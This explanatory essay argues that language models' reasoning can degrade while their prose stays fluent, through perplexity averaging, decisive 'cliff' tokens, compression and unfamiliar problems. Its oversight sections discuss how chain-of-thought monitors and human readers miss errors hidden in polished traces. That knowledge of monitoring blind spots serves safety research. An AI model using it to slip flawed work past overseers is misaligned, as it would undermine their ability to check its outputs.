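# Why degraded AI reasoning still reads fluently, and the problem this creates for oversight

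## What fluent but failing reasoning looks like

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and current ones often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. A model may drop a condition, use the wrong number or drift away from the task while its sentences remain grammatical, orderly and confident in tone. Reasoning is degraded, as the term is used here, when it has become less valid or less suited to its task than what the same model, or an undamaged copy of it, can produce. This matters for AI safety because people and programs supervise models largely by reading what the models write.

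An invented word problem shows the pattern. An orchard has 12 rows of 20 trees. A storm destroys 40 trees. Each surviving tree fills 3 crates, and a crate holds 10 kilograms of fruit. How many kilograms does the orchard yield? Suppose a model answers twice. One answer runs:

> The orchard has 12 × 20 = 240 trees. The storm destroys 40 of them, which leaves 240 − 40 = 200. Each tree fills 3 crates of 10 kilograms, so one tree yields 3 × 10 = 30 kilograms. The harvest therefore comes to 200 × 30 = 6,000 kilograms.

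The other runs:

> The orchard has 12 × 20 = 240 trees. The storm destroys 40 of them, which leaves 240 − 40 = 200. Each tree fills 3 crates of 10 kilograms, so one tree yields 3 × 10 = 30 kilograms. The harvest therefore comes to 240 × 30 = 7,200 kilograms.

The right answer is 6,000, but a reader who checks the second version with a calculator will find no error in its four lines, since 240 × 30 is 7,200. The grammar and tone don't reveal the mistake either. To find it, the reader has to trace where each number came from and compare that with what the problem requires. The harvest depends on the surviving trees, but the last line uses the number of trees before the storm. The only clue on the page is that the 200 from the second sentence is never used afterward.

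### Tokens, traces and two kinds of coherence

A language model builds an answer like this from tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called next-token prediction. The two orchard answers are identical up to the words "comes to", where "200" and "240" both look like reasonable continuations because each is a number of trees, has just appeared and makes a good sentence. Once "240" is in the text, it influences every later prediction, and 7,200 follows from it correctly. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, averages over all tokens, so one wrong numeral barely changes it.

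A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working it writes before its final answer. Developers have models write one because it improves the answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, credit the practice with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, say one reason it helps is that a model performs only a fixed depth of computation for each token, and written steps let it store partial results and continue for as long as the problem requires.

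Fluency is how grammatical, natural and well organised a text is, whether or not it is right. Both orchard answers are fluent, and both have local coherence, meaning that each sentence follows naturally from the ones just before it. But the second answer lacks task coherence, because its steps don't fit together in a way that serves the task. In cognitive science, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) drew a related distinction between formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to accomplish things in the world). It judged that the models of the time handled form very well and function much less consistently. That gap has shrunk a great deal since then, but a single answer can still be strong in form and weak in function.

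### Is it right, is it valid, is it faithful?

People often conflate three questions about machine reasoning: whether the answer is right, whether the trace is a valid derivation of the answer, and whether the trace faithfully records the computation that produced the answer.

Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. The invalid trace in the orchard example also gives the wrong answer, so anyone who knows that the answer is 6,000 can easily catch the fault. If the storm had destroyed no trees, there would have been 240 both before and after it, and a model that used the earlier count in place of the later one would have made the same mistake but gotten the right answer.

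In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a setting where a program can check every line. They used iGSM, which generates artificial school-level word problems and keeps a full record of which quantity depends on which. Their checker verifies that a trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity to be found. They trained a small model from scratch, only on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

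| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Of those invalid traces, share with a fault visible only against the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

Almost all the faults counted in the last column are of the orchard type. At 23 operations, 384 traces with right answers passed every test a reader could apply without going back to the problem, but 377 of them used the wrong inputs in some step. Among invalid traces with right answers, the checker attributed none to bad arithmetic. In 234 of the 377, the answer was still right because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or the step gave the same result anyway. In one problem, the model should have added 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added it to the number of the owl's cells, and both were zero.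 In another 119 traces, a later multiplication by zero wiped out the error.

The 31.6 percent is partly a product of the test, because iGSM does its arithmetic modulo 23 (numbers wrap around, so 21 + 18 makes 16) and its problems are full of zeros. Both make lucky coincidences much more common than in an engineer's calculation. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the figure to large commercial models. The trend is more interesting than the figure itself. A model trained only on valid traces, with no incentive to hide anything, wrote almost perfect derivations on familiar problems and much worse ones on problems a few steps beyond them, so its good record on the familiar problems would have misled anyone who relied on it.

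Their checker tests which quantities a step uses, but not how the step combines them. A last line of "200 + 30 = 230 kilograms" would pass even if addition were the wrong operation. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed every check and still ended on a wrong answer.

Validity is also harder to judge in the long, exploratory traces of larger models, which contain false starts. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 79.6 percent of the erroneous steps in such traces never connect to the final answer, often because the model was trying a direction it later abandoned. Another 6.0 percent served as premises, but the final answer was still correct. A false step in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the whole argument has failed.

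Training does little to ensure that the reasoning behind a right answer is valid. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the published recipes for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, reward a trace largely for reaching the correct final answer, so a trace that gets there through a bad step receives the same reward as a sound one. Methods that grade individual steps exist, but those recipes don't use them.

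Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. A model that had seen the orchard problem in training could recall "6,000" and then write a derivation that is correct and valid but unfaithful. The second orchard answer could be a faithful record of a mistake. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a trace is faithful. One test is to change the 200 in the second sentence to 180, let the model continue, and see whether it now arrives at 5,400. If it still writes 6,000, the answer did not depend on the written step. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the model's internal activity must encode the content of the step and that encoding must help cause the output.

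### Why this is a problem for oversight

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes AI oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Much of this work is reading. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds and studies such methods. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and acknowledges that the company has so far relied on chains of thought to achieve it.

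AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" loosely to mean how well anyone can tell, from all the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Li and colleagues define it more strictly, in terms of a particular monitor, which is a person or program that reads a model's output to catch faults. On their definition, which is more useful here, a fault is monitorable if that monitor detects it better than a simple baseline does. The baseline matters because if nine in ten answers are right, a program that approves everything is correct 90 percent of the time without catching any faults.

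Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for monitorability. A reader can find the error in the second orchard answer whether or not the model actually multiplied 240 by 30 internally. A completely faithful trace is useless to a monitor that can't follow the physics.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring models' chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave, and calls the method imperfect even for that. A slip like 240 for 200 comes with no statement of intent, so the monitor has to redo part of the work to catch it.

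Human readers bring to this a habit that made some sense with human authors. Careful prose took time, and someone who had taken time over the prose had perhaps taken time over the substance. A rough draft was informative too: *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that it used to give reviewers a hint of how much effort had gone into the research, a hint that disappears when every manuscript looks equally professional. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared manuscripts in three preprint archives and found more complex writing in the AI-assisted ones, along with signs that the complex language often covered weak contributions. On an online job platform, *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that before language models, applicants who put in more effort sent stronger written signals to employers. Among applications written with the platform's own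 AI tool, the relation ran the other way. (The old signal was never expensive: over three quarters of the earlier applications had taken less than two minutes.)

These are studies of people writing with AI help, and none of them tests a model's reasoning. The parallel still seems fair, because a model can write "240" as easily as "200", in an equally polished sentence. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi uses the word "epistemia" for the reader's side of the error, which is taking linguistic plausibility as a stand-in for truth. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it, is a related weakness that has been studied for longer. Quattrociocchi also makes the much stronger claim that models cannot judge or reason at all, but the problem for oversight doesn't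 depend on that claim.

That claim would be hard to defend in late 2026. AISI's December primer describes systems that write and run code, work with other agents on open-ended tasks and speed up AI research. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models from earlier in the year reached the right answer 65 percent of the time on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written to be hard for AI. The models' makers have since released newer ones.

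The failures occur at the limit of that competence. Of the 237 solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 130 were correct throughout, 24 (about one in ten) reached the right answer despite a false step, and 83 (about one in three) ended in a wrong answer. As in the orchard example, the wrong answers came with presentable derivations, and a reader may not have an answer key to check them against.

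Yeadon and colleagues also asked people to rate how coherent such solutions were. In a pilot on questions held out from the main study, six annotators scored 18 solutions, and 92.2 percent of the coherence judgements were the same. The researchers dropped the scale. Eighteen solutions is a small sample, but a rating that hardly varies can't separate sound work from unsound. The same annotators did much better at judging whether a solution contained an error at all. Any two of them agreed on that 86 percent of the time, but they agreed on which step contained the error 43 percent of the time.

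## Why next-word prediction keeps prose fluent when reasoning fails

The two orchard answers are worded identically except for one numeral. Most of the tokens in a solution are like the ones the two answers share. A model can therefore get much worse at the few tokens the argument depends on while its text stays about as predictable and readable as before.

### The loss is an average

During its main training, a model works through existing text. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It comes to 0.01 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.99, to 0.11 for 0.90 and to 2.3 for 0.10. The training loss is the average penalty, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a text of n tokens, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with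 Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, write them in this form:

> loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)
>
> perplexity = exp(loss)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Each of the n tokens has a weight of 1/n in that average, whether it is a comma or the number of surviving trees.

This average is a decent measure of fluency. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for rewriting prompts and used cross-entropy, another name for the loss above, as an easily computed way to tell natural text from garble. On a sample of texts, human ratings of fluency rose as cross-entropy fell, with a correlation of 0.94. The relation does not hold at very low values, because text with very low cross-entropy often repeats one word.

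### Which tokens decide?

Grammar and the last few dozen words settle most tokens. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined places in documents of up to 7,000 tokens where a model predicted the next token correctly and confidently. They hid everything except the last 32 tokens, then lengthened the window until the model made the right prediction again. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough, even in government reports and meeting transcripts. The test excluded tokens that the models failed to predict, which may well depend more on distant text. Still, Vakilian and colleagues conclude that the usual training loss heavily favors short-range patterns.

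Fang and colleagues looked for the exceptions. They compared each token's probability given the whole document with its probability given only a short stretch before it. In a collection of government reports, the whole document made fewer than 10 percent of tokens much more probable (by a factor of seven or more). One of their tests asks a model to recall a number from a long list, and the expected reply repeats the words of the question until it reaches the number. Perplexity on the number tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply had almost nothing to do with it. The same held across nine models on a broader set of long-document tasks. Ordinary perplexity had a correlation of −0.18 with the scores, and perplexity on the key tokens alone had one of −0.96. (The sign is negative because lower perplexity is better.)

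Dependence on distant text is only a rough proxy for importance, though, since the 200 that the orchard problem needs is just two sentences back. Studies of mathematical reasoning often use entropy instead, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model gave one token a probability above 99.8 percent. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. The lowest-entropy tokens were word endings and pieces of formulas, while the highest were words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens because the solution can branch there.

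Wang and colleagues also tested whether the forks matter for learning. They used reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards reasoning models for right final answers. When they applied its updates only to the most uncertain fifth of tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with full training, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 problems. Updating only on the other four fifths gave much worse results. Reinforcement learning does push the model to do better on the tokens that matter, which the plain loss hardly does. But it mostly didn't change where the model was uncertain. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87 percent of the most uncertain positions were the same before and after.

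High entropy is only a rough guide to which tokens matter to the reasoning. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the solution, and many of the others only vary the phrasing or the calculation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a stricter test to correct solutions. It replaces a token with each of its most likely alternatives in turn, lets the model finish, and counts the token as critical only if every replacement leads to a wrong answer.

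Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement in *Cliff Tokens*. They studied 1,610 mathematical solutions by seven small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. They had the model finish each solution 64 times from every token and counted the correct answers. A cliff token is one where the share of correct answers drops by more than sampling noise can explain, in practice at least 18 percentage points. They found 709, fewer than one for every two solutions. When Llama-3.1-8B's failed solutions to school-level problems were restarted just before the first cliff token, 60 percent of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 23 percent when they were restarted just after it.

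These figures measure different things, and none of them is the share of tokens that must be right for a solution to succeed, but they all indicate that this share is small.

### Twenty tokens in a thousand

Suppose a correct solution has 1,000 tokens, 20 of them decisive, and degradation lowers the probability the model gives each decisive token from 0.99 to 0.90. The loss on each decisive token rises about tenfold, from 0.010 to 0.105. But the average loss over all 1,000 tokens rises by only 20 × 0.0953 / 1,000, or 0.0019, which raises perplexity by about 0.2 percent. The chance that all 20 decisive tokens are right falls from 0.99²⁰, about 82 percent, to 0.90²⁰, about 12 percent.

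| Probability of each decisive token | Rise in perplexity | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | – | 82% |
| 0.98 | 0.02% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.08% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 0.19% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 1.4% | about 1 in a million |

Even if the model had only a 50 percent chance of getting each decisive token right, perplexity would rise by less than 2 percent. If the fall from 0.99 to 0.90 had affected the other 980 tokens instead, perplexity would have risen by almost 10 percent, and readers would probably have noticed odd wording.

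The perplexity column assumes that perplexity is measured on a correct solution and that the other 980 tokens keep their probabilities. The last column assumes that only the 20 tokens can make the answer wrong, that a single wrong one always does because the model never corrects itself, and that the chance of error at each is independent of the others. Real models break the last two assumptions. Self-correction would raise the 12 percent figure, and so would errors that cluster in the same solutions. If the 20 tokens were always all right or all wrong, 90 percent of solutions would be correct. The example shows how much the two measures can differ and isn't a forecast of any model's accuracy.

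In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a general formula for the chance that a text is correct. With k key tokens among n, it is roughly (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. The orchard example above sets e_non to zero. They were answering a well-known argument that language models must fail on long texts, because an error rate of 1 percent per token would leave only 37 percent of 100-token texts free of errors. Models write coherent pages, so the error rate on most tokens must be lower than that. Arbuzov and colleagues ran no experiments, and they note that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

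The same arithmetic makes small gains in reliability valuable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can get before the chance of finishing it without an error drops below s. If each step succeeds with probability p, that length is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance, it is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 7 when p is 0.90.

Because perplexity is an average over a whole text, it can hide a failure completely. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study how models copy strings of zeros and ones. They prove, for a wide class of current model designs, that if a model copies some string with full confidence at every length, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly while the logarithm of its perplexity on them approaches zero, the best possible value. Their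 experiments compared two strings, one all zeros and the other the same but with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the model's chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, yet its perplexity on the two strings drew closer together. By the same proof, the training loss on the failed string also shrinks toward zero, and so does the signal that would correct the mistake.

Perplexity can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On yes-or-no questions, using the formula from Veličković and colleagues, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but always 99 percent confident has a perplexity of 1.60. A model that is right 85 percent of the time and always 85 percent confident scores better, at 1.53. Perplexity is also an average, so better predictions on some tokens can cancel out worse ones on others, as Dutta, Kwatra and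 colleagues (2024) point out for compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*.

### What sampling protects

The software that picks each token from a model's probabilities usually discards unlikely tokens first. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9, then drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities.

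Suppose that after "The harvest therefore comes to", a model gives "200" a probability of 0.70 and "240" a probability of 0.25, and spreads the remaining 0.05 over thousands of other tokens, most of which would make no sense there. If the software sampled from the full list, it would pick one of those other tokens one time in 20, and a page of text would soon contain strange words. Nucleus sampling removes those tokens but keeps both numbers, and rescaling raises the chance of "240" slightly, from 25 to 26 percent. The method filters out bad wording because bad wording is improbable, but a wrong claim that fits the sentence can be quite probable, and the method doesn't check it against the problem.

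Wang and colleagues found evidence for this division by varying the temperature separately for forking tokens and for all others. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model picks a token. Raising it for the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense. Raising it moderately for the forking tokens improved the scores, while lowering it made the scores worse.

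Always taking the most probable token would fix the example above, but only because the model happened to give the right number the highest probability. In the solutions that Ko and colleagues studied, between 38 and 82 percent of cliff tokens, depending on the model, were the model's most probable token, so this method would have produced them too, given the same preceding text. In Qwen3-8B, almost half of the cliff tokens had a probability above 99 percent. In both model families they compared, these near-certain tokens made up a larger share of cliff tokens in the bigger models, which suggests that random sampling explains less of the failure as models improve. But the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

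### After the wrong number is on the page

In the faulty orchard answer, 7,200 fits after "240 × 30 =" because 6,000 would make the equation false. The model could point out that 240 was the count before the storm, but finished textbook solutions seldom contain such corrections, so the model's skill at continuing text makes it more likely to keep the mistake.

In one example from Ko and colleagues' collection, Llama-3.1-8B had to factor 1,092 and add up its distinct prime factors. The correct factorization is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, so the answer is 25. The model wrote a 7 in place of the 3 and answered 22, the sum of 2, 7 and 13, so its later work was consistent with the false factorization. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which errors often start at a few early points, after which the reasoning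 is "locally coherent but globally incorrect". The paper reports that these points coincide with spikes in entropy. The near-certain cliffs in Qwen3-8B are a counterexample, since the model went wrong there without visible hesitation. Both kinds of failure probably occur. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes a similar split between committed failure, in which a model settles on a wrong path early, and persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles and its uncertainty builds to the end.

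An earlier error can also make new errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They measured whether the model did the next addition correctly from whatever total it had, so that old mistakes carried forward didn't count as new ones. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models showed the same effect. Sinha and colleagues suspect the training objective causes it, since the most likely continuation of an error-filled record is another error.

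Models that write out their reasoning before each reply did not show the effect. They also carried out many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, could complete more than 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at four. So training can weaken a model's tendency to agree with its earlier errors. Even the small models of Ko and colleagues still reached the right answer in 32 percent of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token. In one of these solutions, the success rate had fallen to 16 percent when the model wrote "But wait" and began to redo its arithmetic. The rate then climbed to 80 percent.

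### Does a model have separate machinery for grammar?

Prose may also stay fluent when reasoning fails because grammar and reasoning depend on different parts of the model. This idea comes from neuroscience, where some researchers hold that the human brain has a language network that responds to words and sentences but not to mathematics, music or computer code. Others dispute how separate that network is.

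*Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, builds on this picture to distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence covers the structure of words and sentences and the meanings of individual words. Functional competence covers formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding. The faulty orchard answer fails at keeping track of the situation because it stops accounting for the storm. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might do better at functional tasks if the two competences were as distinct in them as in the brain, whether through design or training.

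*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) checked whether training had already produced such a separation. The study used five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and ten tasks, five formal and five functional. One formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". One functional task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

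For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that is enough to do the task. To test a candidate, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the internal values outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit contained what the task required. They accepted circuits that recovered at least 85 percent of the full model's performance. On average, these circuits contained between about 0.7 and 3 percent of the network's connections.

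Hanna and colleagues then compared the circuits in two ways. The first was overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. A single grammar network should produce much heavier overlap among the formal circuits. The second was how well one task's circuit could do another task, where 1 means as well as the full model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the two kinds, depending on the direction. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The grouping was even clearer when they repeated the analysis with individual neurons.

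This is modest evidence for separate mechanisms. Circuits transferred better within each kind of task than between kinds, but a score of 0.11 means that even related circuits mostly could not replace one another. The low overlap makes it plausible that damage could break a functional task and leave subject–verb agreement intact. Hanna and colleagues did not disable one kind of circuit and measure performance on the other kind of task to test this. Their tasks also end after a token or so, which makes them a poor stand-in for a thousand-token derivation, and the models had not been trained as assistants or reasoners.

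However, every circuit in the study, formal or functional, included all of the network's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token's internal representation between the steps that combine information from different tokens. Serious damage to those blocks would presumably hurt both grammar and reasoning.

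## What damages reasoning and spares the prose

Engineers routinely damage language models on purpose to make them cheaper to run. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, means rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and the share of zeros is called the sparsity. Both methods alter weights throughout the network, so they offer a rough test of whether general damage affects reasoning and prose equally.

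### Compressed models

For years, engineers judged compressed models mainly by perplexity. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) showed that this missed much of the damage. When Vicuna, a family of open chatbots with 7 to 33 billion weights, was compressed, perplexity hardly changed until sparsity reached 45 to 60 percent. But on short factual questions, several pruning methods kept the score within 5 percent of the original model's only up to 20 to 25 percent sparsity, and none did at 30 to 35 percent. The wrong answers were still "fluent, consistent, and coherent".

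But much of what these models lost was stored facts rather than the ability to reason. Models with half their weights removed still answered well when the researchers put documents containing the answer into the prompt.

Accuracy scores can hide damage too. Dutta and colleagues compared quantized models with their originals on seven standard tests and found that accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percent. Yet up to 13.6 percent of the answers had flipped, with roughly as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Random damage can correct about as many answers as it spoils because models favor their wrong answers by smaller margins, so a small disturbance overturns a larger share of them. On one multiple-choice test, Llama-2-70B's preferred option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong.

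Flips were most common when the model had to work through several steps. They affected 12 to 30 percent of answers to school-level word problems but only 2 to 4 percent of answers to trivia questions.

Perplexity can stay the same after compression because gains on some tokens offset losses on others. The quantized models' log-probabilities looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added. Suppose compression raises the probability of one correct token from 0.40 to 0.66 and lowers that of another from 0.60 to 0.36. The product is about 0.24 both times, so perplexity barely changes. If the first token is a choice between "therefore" and "so" and the second is the number of surviving trees, the model has become worse at the problem. Dutta and colleagues call the noise an analogy and don't claim that compression works exactly this way.

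The clearest recent comparison of language and calculation comes from *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), which compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on two groups of financial tasks. In the classification tasks, the model chose a label, such as the sentiment of a sentence from the financial press. In the numerical question-answering tasks, it had to find figures in company reports and tables, and often combine them in several steps. The paper also measured the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text.

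| Version of the model | Perplexity | Classification score | Numerical questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7% |
| SmoothQuant (8-bit) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9% |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2% |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0% |
| Simple rounding (4-bit) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6% |
| SparseGPT (half the weights removed) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4% |
| Wanda (half the weights removed) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9% |

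GPTQ fits the pattern best. Its perplexity rose by 4 percent and its classification score fell by less than a point, but it lost 5.5 points on the numerical questions. AWQ had worse perplexity than GPTQ but lost only 1.7 points on those questions, so anyone choosing between them by perplexity would have picked the one that was worse at calculation.

The contrast between numerical and classification tasks is less clear with pruning. Wanda cut the numerical score by about two thirds, but it also cut the classification score by almost 30 percent. SparseGPT barely lowered the score for sentiment labels (from 79.0 to 77.7), but it lowered the score on yes-or-no questions about gold-market headlines from 67.9 to 23.7. The comparison also somewhat favors classification, because Ye and colleagues read the labels from the model's probabilities, so the model didn't have to write anything. In the numerical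 tasks it had to write out a solution, which one bad token could spoil.

The researchers sorted 1,131 wrong answers that models compressed with GPTQ and SparseGPT gave to numerical questions the uncompressed model had answered correctly. Faulty reasoning accounted for 38 percent and bad arithmetic for 29 percent. Most of the rest had the wrong unit or scale, or took the wrong figure from the report. Only 32 answers, about 3 percent, had formatting errors.

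### Why compression might favor wording

Compression methods such as GPTQ and Wanda run a sample of text through the model and use the results to decide how to round the weights or which to remove. This calibration text is usually generic text from an encyclopedia or the web. As the previous section explained, most tokens in such text depend on grammar and the last few dozen words. A method that preserves behavior on typical text may therefore mostly preserve the model's wording.

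Ye and colleagues have some evidence for this. Simple rounding and GPTQ both store weights in 4 bits, but only GPTQ uses calibration text. The classification loss was 3.7 points with rounding and 0.7 with GPTQ, while the numerical loss was about the same (5.1 points with rounding, 5.5 with GPTQ). The two methods differ in other ways, so the researchers also kept each method fixed and changed only the text. Calibrating on examples of financial tasks instead of encyclopedia articles recovered 8 to 9 points on the numerical questions for both pruned models. Switching to a different generic text gave no consistent improvement. The financial examples matched the tests in both subject and format, and the researchers couldn't separate those two effects.

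Quantization can also damage a model internally without raising perplexity. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) compared the original Gemma-2-2B with quantized versions using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, or features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize. Duan ran the same text through each version and measured how closely each feature's activity matched the original's. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6 percent, but 18.7 percent of the active features had a correlation with the original of 0.9 or below. At 6 bits, almost half the features had degraded this far, while perplexity was 4 percent worse than the original's when measured one way and better when measured another.

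Duan's main results are about features rather than reasoning. A feature with a correlation of 0.85 may still work, and at 7 bits no feature's correlation fell below 0.5. The results matter for oversight because auditors might use such features to examine an unquantized model. If the company then deploys a quantized copy, some of what the auditors learned may no longer apply.

### Do larger models withstand it better?

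The evidence on whether larger models withstand damage better seems to conflict. Wanda lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the numerical questions by 40.8 points, but lowered the 70-billion-parameter version's by only 11.4. Dutta and colleagues also found fewer flips in larger models. But in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger models repair less of the damage.

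Their test checked whether a model could keep track of a very simple situation. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". "John" would be just as grammatical, as 240 was in the orchard answer. Components called retrieval heads find the right name in the text and raise its score, and others called copy-suppression heads lower it. When the researchers disabled retrieval heads, the copy-suppression heads lowered the score less, which offset part of the drop. Other components offset more of it.

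Gupta and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the point where the disabled heads had been contributing 0.5 logits in favor of "Mary". (Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and losing 0.5 cuts the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 40 percent.) A model with 410 million parameters compensated for the whole loss. In one with 12 billion, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. The smaller model had much more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. Rounding the retrieval heads to 4 bits gave a similar trend, and the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55 percent in the smallest model to 91 percent in the largest.

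These results can both be true. Gupta and colleagues compared models after equal damage, while Ye and colleagues applied the same compression to each model and measured how well it still performed. The same compression may do less initial damage to a larger network. Ye and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because more of its weights are redundant. The name-completion result is narrow. Undamaged models scored "Mary" about 4.3 logits higher, or odds of 75 to 1, so losing half a logit would rarely change the answer. The quantization was also simulated.

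Size is not the only thing that matters, and a model that scores well before compression may not score well afterward. Before compression, Qwen3-8B was nearly as good at the numerical questions as the 70-billion-parameter Llama (74.7 percent against 77.3), but it lost 22 points when compressed with Wanda, twice as many as the Llama lost.

### Unfamiliar problems

A model with all its weights intact can also fail in this way when a problem differs from the ones it was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with a made-up task and full control over the model's training data. The task has two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem consists of two operations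 in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. They counted how often the whole output was exactly right. They also computed a BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many short sequences the output shares with the correct text.

| Test problems | Entire output right | BLEU |
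|---|---|---|
| Same pairs as in training | 100% | 1.00 |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.69 |
| One familiar operation and one new one | 0% | 0.45 |
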